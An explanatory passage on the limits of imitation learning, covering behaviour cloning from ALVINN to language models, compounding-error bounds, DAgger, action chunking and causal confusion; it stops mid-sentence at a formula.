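# The limits of learning by imitating people, and the proposed alternatives

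## What imitation learning is and where it is used

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. The recordings pair each situation with what the person did in it, and training pushes the system towards doing the same, so nobody has to state the goal of the task. Engineers have used the method to steer cars, fly helicopters, play video games and control robot arms. The training of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also begins with imitation learning.

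The main alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out, receives a score and learns to do more of what scored well. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two by what the human expert supplies. In reinforcement learning, the expert supplies rewards for good and bad actions, while in imitation learning the expert demonstrates the task.

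### A van that learned to steer

The standard early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University to drive the Navlab, a modified Chevy van. The first version was trained on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, and Pomerleau still only hoped to train it on a person's driving. He reported in *ALVINN* (1988) that the network could follow a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

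A later version did learn from a driver. Pomerleau called this training "on-the-fly" in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, fed 960 input units. These connected to five hidden units, which connected to 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the computer adjusted the network's weights to bring its output for each image closer to the direction the person was steering. After about five minutes, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training.

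A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording contained no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau had to create them with software that shifted each image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match. Without these examples, a small drift could leave the van facing views it had not been trained on, where it would steer worse and drift further, a problem called compounding error.

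The van can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. The state is the situation at a given moment, including the van's position on the road, its speed and what is ahead of it. ALVINN had only a camera's view of the state, which researchers call an observation. The action is the steering direction. A demonstration is a record of a drive, stored as a sequence of states with the action the driver took in each. The driver is the demonstrator. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. ALVINN's policy is the network with its trained weights.

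Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, place these pieces in a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions. At step $h$ the van is in state $x_h$ and the policy picks an action $a_h$. The reward function assigns a number $r_h$ to that state and action, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state $x_{h+1}$. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the van got there. The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps. ALVINN could process 25 images a second, so for a half-mile drive at 20 miles per hour, which takes 90 seconds, $H$ is about 2,250 steering decisions.

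A reward function for driving might give one point for every moment in lane and take away a thousand for a collision. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then the total reward it can expect over the drive:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

In reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a policy with a high $J$ by acting and observing the rewards. An imitation learner has only demonstrations, and it aims to do about as well as the demonstrator on a reward function it never observes. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the demonstrator is good, so a learner can meet this aim by copying a poor driver and still drive poorly.

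### The behaviour cloning objective

The simplest form of imitation learning, and still the most common, is behaviour cloning. It treats copying as ordinary prediction: given the state, predict the demonstrator's action. Suppose there are $n$ recorded drives, and write $\Pi$ for the set of policies that the network can represent. Behaviour cloning chooses

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)$$

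For each recorded moment, the formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action the driver took, then adds up these terms. A term is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

In ten recorded drives, a driver reached the same fork in the road and went left eight times and right twice. If a policy goes left with probability $p$, its loss on these drives is $-8\log p - 2\log(1-p)$. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 6.93 for a policy that picks a direction at random ($p = 0.5$). It is 9.29 for one that almost always goes left ($p = 0.99$), because that policy gives right turns such a low probability. The loss is lowest, at 5.00, when $p = 0.8$, which is how often the driver went left. If the two right turns were mistakes, a policy that minimizes this loss will repeat them at the same rate, because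 the formula doesn't include which direction is better.

The loss sums logarithms because the probability of a whole recorded drive is a product of the chance of each action under the policy and the chance of each next state given that action. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the next states do not depend on the policy. Minimising the loss therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded drives most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation.

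ALVINN was trained to produce a smooth hill of activation across its 30 output units, centred on the driver's direction. Pomerleau compared that hill to a probability density for the correct direction. At forks in the road, the 1988 network could output two widely different directions at once, and its steering swung between them. Current robot policies handle such cases better by using generative models, which can represent several distinct courses of action without blending them. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) list diffusion models, which are also used to generate images, among the common choices in their paper on *LeRobot*, an open-source library for robot learning.

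### Language models as imitators

Writing, like driving, can be described as a sequence of states and actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The transition appends the token to the text, and only the reward function is missing. For example, if the text so far is "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence.

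Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the loss for a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens in a form equivalent to

$$-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Apart from the division by length, this is the behaviour cloning loss with tokens in place of steering directions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) accordingly classes next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

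The analogy between training a language model and imitation learning is weaker for the data. Foster and colleagues assume that all the demonstrations come from one expert policy. Web text has millions of authors, who disagree with one another and write for different readers, and the model usually has to infer from context what sort of author wrote the text it is continuing. Few of those authors were demonstrating a task, such as how to answer questions. A published page also doesn't record its author's actions in order, as a recording of someone driving does. The author may have written the ending first and deleted half the middle, but the model is trained only on the finished text, in reading order.

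Supervised fine-tuning is closer to ALVINN. Developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of example answers, chosen to show how it should respond. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls this step behavioural cloning and uses the same summed logarithm, though the "expert" that wrote its examples was another language model. As models improve, they often provide the demonstrations instead of people.

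### Why people imitate

Showing a behaviour is often easier than scoring it. Any driver can demonstrate an hour of good driving, but a reward function for driving would have to specify how to weigh a smooth turn against a late one, when crossing the centre line is acceptable, and what to do about a cyclist. Sun and van der Schaar cite ALVINN as a case where the goal is hard to express as a reward, and they say the same of the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers.

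The other attraction is safety during training. A cloned policy can complete its training before it moves anything, whereas a reinforcement learner has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. This is unacceptable for a van and at least expensive for a robot arm. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning in robots, points out that real attempts use up time, equipment and human supervision, and that a failure may break something or leave the robot stuck.

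Imitation also helps when the reward is clear but hard to reach. Winning at Go is easy to define, but random play almost never beats a competent opponent, so a reinforcement learner that starts with random moves rarely gets a reward to learn from. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat top professionals, first learned from records of human games.

These advantages shrink when trial and error is easy and safe. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* describes how the robotics company Figure taught its humanoid robots to walk in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage. Simulation has so far worked less well for handling objects, and most developers still want recordings of people for that.

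### Narrow records

A policy usually learns from a record that covers one kind of behaviour in a limited range of situations. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, for example, Pomerleau trained separate ALVINN networks for a dirt access road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, because he had found this more efficient than training one network for everything. Each could drive for up to half a mile, until it reached a dead end or a difficult intersection.

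The network could fail even on the road where it was trained. It easily learned to drive well along a poorly defined dirt track with a ditch on the right, but on the way back it swerved from one edge to the other. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road itself. The network had been steering mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left. The ditch was on the right in every training drive, so the training data did not distinguish following the ditch from following the road.

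Larger datasets have widened the range of situations that imitation-trained policies can handle, but have not made them reliable in unfamiliar ones. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on robot policies built from models pretrained on web images and text. It reports evidence that some policies with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Web text is far broader than any robot dataset, but it too records mainly one kind of behaviour, writing.

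### Imitation in 2026

Robotics still relies heavily on behavior cloning. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) describes imitation on large sets of demonstrations as the typical way to train vision-language-action models, which Kadam and Parsa survey. The data mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person makes the decisions and the robot carries out the movements. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released the largest open collection so far in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, with 134,806 episodes across 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours.

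Policies cloned from this collection can fold boxes and pull credit cards out of wallets, but reliability varies widely by task. One comparison of network designs trained them on a separate internal dataset of 7,000 hours. The design with the best average progress fully succeeded in 73.5% of attempts at throwing plastic bottles into a bin, 23.2% at loading a dish rack and 2.0% at turning mugs the right way up. Allshire and colleagues expect plain cloning to be enough for simple tasks and harder skills to need further rounds of correction.

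In May 2026, a startup called Shift responded to the demand for recordings by offering to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps, so that it could sell the footage to robotics companies. *CAPEX* (2026) still uses imitation learning, but tries to replace the human operator with a general-purpose AI model that controls the robot. Its method for deciding how often the model should stop and replan yielded 4.3 times as many successful demonstrations and cut the cost of each by 80%. Policies trained on these demonstrations performed nearly as well as those trained on matched human demonstrations.

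Leading language models have moved further from pure copying. They still learn first by imitation, through pretraining and then supervised fine-tuning, but then go through reinforcement learning. For conversation, the reward commonly comes from people's comparisons of answers (preference learning); for mathematics, it can come from checking the final result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this later training, reports that a search agent needed fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning "had anything well-formed enough to grade". It also explains that developers don't stop at examples because imitation can teach whatever somebody can demonstrate, but not what people can only judge. Its further claim, that a copy can at best equal its demonstrator, holds up well enough as a rule of thumb but is a little too strong. At the fork above, a policy that always took the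 more frequent branch would beat a driver who sometimes turned right by mistake.

Three questions matter to anyone who relies on a system trained this way. The first is whether it behaves well when it acts on its own, in situations that its own actions helped create. The second is whether people can see what it learned, as Pomerleau could in the case of the five hidden units and the ditch. The third is whether it learned what people wanted or only what they happened to do while being recorded.

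## How small copying errors grow over a long task

Errors compound because a cloned policy learns from situations the demonstrator reached but has to act in situations it reaches itself. Each steering error can take the van to a view that is rarer in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. Pomerleau's shifted camera images covered only one kind of drift.

### The square of the horizon

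Foster and colleagues trace the classical analysis to Ross and Bagnell (2010). Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance, averaged over the steps of a task, that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator in a situation that the demonstrator reached. Training tries to make this number small. A task of $H$ steps then contains at least one such slip with probability at most $H\varepsilon$. In the worst case a slip ruins the whole attempt, which costs at most $R$, the largest total reward available. So

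$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le R H \varepsilon$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the copy. If each step is worth up to one point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound becomes $\varepsilon H^2$. Doubling the length of the task doubles the chances to slip, and it also doubles what a slip can cost.

For example, a policy might slip with probability 0.001 at each step and never recover. By step $t$ it has gone wrong with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and adding this up over the task gives the expected number of lost steps:

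$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = H - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

If the policy recovers at once, each slip costs one step and the expected loss is only $H\varepsilon$.

| Steps in the task | Steps lost without recovery | Steps lost with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 2,250 | 1,356 | 2.25 |

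If the learner can't recover from an error, going from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the number of steps lost. On ALVINN's half-mile drive of 2,250 steps, the van would be lost for about 60% of the way. The growth has slowed by then because the number of lost steps can't exceed the total number of steps in the drive.

In the standard analysis, $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. Because the loss can grow with the square of the task's length, a task twice as long may need four times as many demonstrations to keep the loss the same. Ross and Bagnell found a problem with only three states in which the loss does grow with the square of the length for a given $\varepsilon$.

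### Asking the demonstrator again

The table suggests teaching the policy to recover, which ordinary recordings rarely show. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects the missing lessons as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
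4. Add her answers to the training data, retrain on everything and go back to step 2.

In the van example, the driver would look at frames from a drive where the network steered and the van drifted towards the ditch, and mark how she would have steered in each.

How much this helps depends on how forgiving the task is. Recoverability, written $\mu$, is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

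$$\mu = \max_{x,a,h}\left(Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x,\pi^\star(x)) - Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x,a)\right)_+$$

Here $Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x,a)$ is the reward still to come if someone takes action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$ and the expert does the rest. The plus sign turns negative differences into zero. On a wide, empty road, a bad turn of the wheel sets the driver back only a moment, so $\mu$ is around 1. On a mountain road without a barrier, it may end the drive, so $\mu$ is close to $H$. DAgger's loss is at most proportional to $\mu H/n$, while the classical bound for plain cloning is proportional to $H^2/n$. DAgger's bound is therefore much smaller on the empty road but no better on the mountain road.

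DAgger takes up the expert's time. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a variant in which a person reviews failed attempts and marks when someone should have stepped in. The expert then demonstrates a correction from that point. For a simulated robot that had learned to screw a leg onto a table from 200 demonstrations, they collected 40 corrections in each of three rounds. They had to repeat this for every setting they compared, and because of the labour they compared fewer settings than in their other experiments. A simulator can easily return the robot to where it was before it failed. On a real road, the policy would have to make its mistakes in traffic, so DAgger gives up some of the safety that makes cloning attractive.

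### When length costs little or nothing

The classical analysis keeps the slip rate fixed while the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead keep the number of demonstrations fixed. For behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network can represent, which they take to be finite to keep the mathematics simple. The horizon does not appear. If the total reward is bounded, say one point for arriving, a longer task costs nothing extra. If every step is worth up to a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length.

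With a million possible policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 recorded drives, the bound is 1.4% of the total reward. The classical bound has an extra factor of $H$, so for a drive of 2,250 steps it would exceed the total reward and guarantee nothing.

The proof counts whole drives instead of steps. A drive goes the same way under either driver until the first moment when the copy and the demonstrator would choose differently. The chance that they disagree somewhere on a drive is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so an error rate measured on the demonstrator's drives also applies to the copy's. Checking a copy also doesn't take more recorded drives when the drives are longer. A copy that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere on one drive in ten has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of matching all of a hundred recorded drives.

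This is consistent with the table. A drive of 200 steps provides twice as many examples to learn from as a drive of 100. If that halves the slip rate to 0.0005, the expected loss without recovery is 9.7 steps, which is twice the loss at 100 steps, compared with almost four times when the slip rate stays fixed.

The result holds only if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. The network must also share its parameters across steps, as nearly all networks in practice do. If each step had its own policy, a longer drive would give each policy no more training data than a short one, and the error could again grow with the square of the drive's length.

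Under these conditions, no method can beat linear growth on every problem with a reward at each step, even if it can consult the expert throughout training and $\mu$ is 1. DAgger can still do better than cloning on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step example, which they concede is somewhat contrived. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, but a good second action makes up for a bad first one. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule from the recordings, while DAgger only needs to learn the correction.

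The guarantee is weaker for experts whose actions vary, as people's tend to. One differing action is no longer enough to rule out a policy, and the loss falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$, and letting the learner question the expert does not prevent this in general. The number grows linearly with $H$ if no single action, better or worse than the expert's, changes the outcome by more than a fixed amount. The network may also be unable to represent a human expert's policy. Whether the remaining mismatch is then multiplied by $H$ depends on how it is measured.

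Foster and colleagues avoided that mismatch in their experiments by using a trained network as the expert and giving the copy the same architecture with fresh weights. They tested Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure must walk to the right, and the Atari game Beamrider. Horizons ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and rewards were rescaled to remove the effect of length. As the horizon lengthened, the copy's shortfall hardly changed in Walker2d, shrank slightly in Beamrider, and grew slightly in a simple game of steering a car around obstacles.

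The clearest exception was in text, where a small language model had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. With the number of examples fixed, it did worse on longer strings. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert, and a measure based on the size of the expert's weights grew with the horizon. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the theory, in which a rule that is harder to learn means a larger $|\Pi|$.

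### Continuous actions

Counting whole drives works only if the copy can match the expert exactly on most of them. A language model can, because it picks from a finite list of tokens. If a driver turns the wheel by 12.37 degrees, a steering network may come within a hundredth of a degree but will almost never match the angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can approximate a smooth rule arbitrarily closely and still have no chance of an exact match. The copy then deviates slightly from the expert on every drive from the start, and how well it drives depends on whether these deviations shrink or grow.

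One would expect them to shrink in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues require this stability both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. They nevertheless find problems in which a learner can get its error on the expert's states down to $\varepsilon_n$, while its error in use is at least a constant times

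$$\min\left\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how abruptly the copy's actions can change from one state to the next. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result applies to "simple" copies, which are smooth, react only to the current state and have the same random noise everywhere. The choice of training method makes no difference, so long as the learner works from recordings and cannot practise in the system.

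The proof uses two candidate systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has two coordinates. The informative demonstrations move only along the second coordinate, where the systems respond identically and their experts take the same actions. The experts would correct a deviation along the first coordinate differently, but the demonstrations never show this.

Let $a$ be the strength of the copy's reaction to such a deviation. In one version of the construction, a copy that matches the experts along the second coordinate multiplies the deviation at each step by $1.5 + a$ in the first system and by $a - 0.875$ in the second. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier is between −1 and 1, so $a$ must be between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of $a$ shrinks deviations in both systems. The best compromise,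 about −0.31, makes deviations grow by about 19% a step in both.

Either system would stay stable if the learner took no action, but that would not be imitation. In one of the systems, the expert's action along the second coordinate cancels the link between the coordinates that kept the system stable without any action. The expert makes up for this with a correction along the first coordinate, but the learner never sees that correction. The first small deviation comes from another part of the construction, where the expert follows a rule that no learner can copy exactly from a limited number of examples.

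If the system is unstable by itself, copying errors can grow by a factor of $2^H$ over a task of $H$ steps. This holds for every kind of copy and every method that learns only from recordings of the expert.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their hard stable system, ordinary cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but its error when the policy was run rose. A developer who tracked only the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped their effects. The system is a deliberate worst case, so the result is not evidence of how often real robots face similar conditions.

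A more complex imitating policy can avoid this result. Diffusion policies, which can vary their randomness with the state, did better than ordinary cloning on the hard system. Action chunking, in which a policy executes several predicted actions before its next observation, did better still. Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path, and its error when run then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task.

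### Looking less often

A robot that imitates people can do better if it executes a chunk of several actions before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Deviations can grow even in a system that is stable by itself, because the copy reacts to them in a way that makes them worse. During a chunk the copy doesn't react, so the system has time to damp the deviation. The researchers prove that with long enough chunks, the copy's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, however long the task. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. Predicting a long sequence doesn't help if the robot executes only the first action before predicting again.

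Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it requires the system to be stable without feedback from the policy. Robot arms usually meet this condition if the policy only sets the hand's target position and a fast low-level controller moves it there. For other systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend using software to add small random nudges to the expert's actions as she works, while recording the actions she intended. A driver whose wheel is repeatedly nudged has to keep steering back, so a single round of data collection captures recoveries. Some drives should be recorded without nudges, or the policy will learn only from paths that the noise has shifted.

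Zeng and colleagues doubt that compounding error is the main reason chunking helps in practice. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, whereas people act on memory. A person may pause before gripping a table leg, but a policy with two frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may hover until time runs out. Executing a whole chunk of actions gets the policy past the pause.

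On the table-leg task, policies that copied people did best when they executed several actions at a time. Policies that copied a memoryless scripted expert did best when they took a new observation after every action. When the researchers added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, executing several actions at a time became useful again.

They also tested whether compounding error could be the explanation. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, executing four actions at a time still worked best, as one would expect if compounding error mattered. This advantage disappeared with 200 or more demonstrations. For policies that copied the expert with pauses, the three rounds of corrections did not noticeably change the best chunk length.

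Zeng and colleagues prefer to give policies a longer memory. Developers have mostly avoided this because it can lead a policy to learn the wrong cues. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert that paused, the best policies received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time. They succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

One result still counts against Zeng and colleagues. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that action chunks helped a lot, even though the policy saw the full state and the expert used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small, or that the expert, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, distorted the data. Their direct test of compounding error covers one simulated task. Most plausibly, compounding error matters most when demonstrations are scarce,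 and the memory problem remains when they are plentiful.

### Stopping in unfamiliar conditions

All these guarantees assume that the world responds the same way when the policy is used as it did during the recordings. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) drops this assumption and allows the policy to stop. Its example is a self-driving car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. However much dry-road data the car has, it can't learn from that data how the expert would drive on ice.

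The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with the policies that agree with every recorded action. One of them drives, a small set of others serve as validators, and the car stops as soon as any validator would act differently. In ALVINN's case, a policy that follows the ditch and a policy that follows the road agree on every outward drive. They disagree on the way back, when the ditch is on the other side, so the van would stop instead of swerving. To choose the validators, the learner also needs recordings of the expert in the new conditions, but these don't have to include the actions. They could be dashcam footage without steering angles, for example.

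Goel and colleagues prove that the policy rarely stops in the old conditions and that in the new ones it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. A few validators are enough. If someone draws 99 validators and one more policy at random from the same pool, that policy is the first to disagree with the driver at most 1% of the time, because each of the 100 is equally likely to be first. For deterministic policies with a bounded total cost, the number of recordings needed does not grow with the horizon $H$, whereas an older method applied separately at each step would need a number proportional to $H^2$.

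The guarantee does not account for what happens after the stop. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but a helicopter would first need a safe way to stop.

### Whether long texts must fail

A popular argument holds that a text generator's chance of producing a correct text must fall exponentially as the text gets longer. If each token has a fixed, independent chance $e$ of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins the text, then a text of $H$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^H$. For $e = 0.001$, that is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 5,000.

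The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the chance that a text has no errors. The expected number of ruined tokens is in the no-recovery column of the table, and it grows at most with the square of the length. The assumptions are also doubtful. A model can follow a wrong step with a correction, because its earlier text is part of its input for each new token. The slip rate also need not stay fixed, since longer training examples give the model more to learn from and can lower the rate enough to offset the extra chances to slip.

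According to Simchowitz and colleagues, compounding error for discrete tokens grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. Their result that error can grow exponentially in stable systems also depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions. For plain text, the response is known exactly, because each new token is appended to the text.

The most favourable results of Foster and colleagues don't apply to text. Human authors don't always continue the same passage in the same way, so the quadratic dependence on length can return, and the bracket experiment shows that longer outputs can require a rule that is harder to learn. A language model may therefore become less reliable over long outputs, but none of these results shows that its reliability must fall exponentially.

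A robot's copying errors can provably grow exponentially, even in stable systems, if the copy is simple and the demonstrations are narrow. Rounding the robot's movements to a finite list of actions would not give it the guarantees that hold for text, because the rounding errors can also grow exponentially.

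## What demonstrations leave out

A learner that imitates a person can fail even when its errors are rare, because a recording of the person's actions leaves out most of what produced them. The recording doesn't show why the person acted or what they knew that the learner doesn't. It also contains no example of the task done better than the person did it.

### Why the driver braked

A policy that learns by imitation can mistake something that accompanies an action for its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. They imagine two identical networks that learn from the same drives, one with the full view and the other with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the network that sees the dashboard drives worse, despite having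 more information, because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

The false rule fits the recordings very well. If the driver stops once a minute and the camera takes 25 images a second, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on two of each minute's 1,500 images: the first image of the stop, when the light is still off, and the first image after it, when the light is still on. The rule agrees with the driver 99.87% of the time. But when the policy drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

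Under Foster and colleagues' whole-drive analysis, this policy would be a bad copy, since it disagrees with the driver on every drive that includes a stop. The network should therefore learn to watch the road if it has enough recordings, but it may need a great many.

De Haan and colleagues found this pattern in five simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They gave some policies the expert's previous action as an extra input, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. Comparison policies had the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations, but without this input. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison policies, or never did. In Pong,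 the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the comparison policy but played worse.

A memory of recent events can also reveal the previous action. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V, in which one driving policy saw the car's recent path and another did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, but its distance score was 145, compared with 269 for the other policy, and it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, and the original experimenters had not attributed the results specifically to causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of the error the copycat problem. The problem may be worst when data are scarce, since Zeng and colleagues' robots benefited from a longer memory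 when demonstrations were plentiful.

Statistics from the recordings alone may not distinguish a cause of the expert's action from something that merely occurs alongside it. In the hill task, the previous state and action fully determine the present state, so the present state adds almost no information once they are known. De Haan and colleagues measured how much each input still revealed about the expert's action once the others were known. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the false one added 0.027.

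Their remedy is to experiment:

1. Train one network to imitate the expert with a random subset of its inputs hidden each time, and tell it which ones are hidden.
2. Let the network act with different subsets visible, and record the total reward of each attempt.
3. Estimate how much each input contributes to the reward, and keep the ones that help.

For Pong, the method first compresses each image to 30 numbers. Those numbers have about a billion possible subsets, so it estimates one weight per number instead of trying every subset. It found the true causes in the hill and hopping tasks within tens of attempts. In Pong and UpNDown, it did as well as a policy that had never seen the previous action.

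This version needs a reward for each attempt, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. A second version asks the expert what she would do in the situations where the subsets disagree most. It needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds of queries in the hill task and tens of thousands in the hopping task to reach similar rewards. However, it did not work on the Atari games. Both versions also need inputs that separate causes from things that merely accompany them. When the researchers mixed the inputs of the hill task together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

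*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both rewards and expert queries by choosing the system's starting state. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never hides an input that really influences the expert, and tests the method on two simple control systems.

### Deciding in advance what a policy may see

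A learner may not need to experiment to find the false cue if someone already knows which variables affect which. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) had an ant-like robot cross a simulated maze in a wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. The compass reading was correlated with the expert's turns in the recordings, but the correlation changed with the wind. Their algorithm uses a diagram of the causal links to work out that the learner should ignore the compass.

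In the medium-sized maze, ordinary cloning never reached the goal. Cloning without the compass reached it in 77.9% of attempts, compared with 87.6% for the expert. In the large maze, the rates were 39.8% and 55.9%, because compounding error remained. The benefit was much less clear for a humanoid robot in a large maze, where cloning succeeded 5% of the time with the false cue and 8% without it, a difference within the sampling error.

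Tagor and colleagues also trained policies with three other methods, each with and without the false cue. Both versions did about equally well when the hidden conditions matched those in the recordings. A developer who tested only under those conditions would not have noticed the problem. The method's main limitation is that somebody has to supply a correct diagram.

Sometimes the unreliable cue is a noisy measurement of something the expert really used. Doctors may respond to the severity of an illness, while the data contain only a laboratory reading that another hospital's equipment would measure differently. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, propose a method called CausIL, which looks for the action the expert would choose most often for a patient with visible condition $s$ if the hidden severity $u$ varied as it does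 in the whole population:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_u P(u)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi_E(s,u)=a]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's rule, and the term in bold is 1 if that rule gives action $a$ and 0 otherwise. Nobody recorded $u$, but the noisy reading and the patient's previous condition both contain some information about it. If they contain enough, CausIL can estimate the sum from recordings alone.

Bo and Ghassami tested this on real vital signs from intensive care. The dataset didn't include treatments, so they simulated the doctor's decisions with a rule. CausIL matched these decisions better than cloning did when the mix of patients or the measurement process changed. The drawback of this robustness is that the finished policy doesn't use laboratory results, so two patients with the same vital signs get the same treatment even if those results are very different.

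### What the demonstrator knew

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a smaller example to show what goes wrong when the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert has been told which box contains the prize, so she always opens that one. The recordings show her choices and the prizes, but not what she was told.

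A model that learns from these recordings correctly predicts that she will open each box half the time and that she will always find the prize. If the model then has to choose, it picks a box at random and is certain that the prize is inside. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice would have been. The correct calculation distinguishes between observing an informed person's action $a$ and making the choice oneself, which statisticians write as $\mathrm{do}(a)$:

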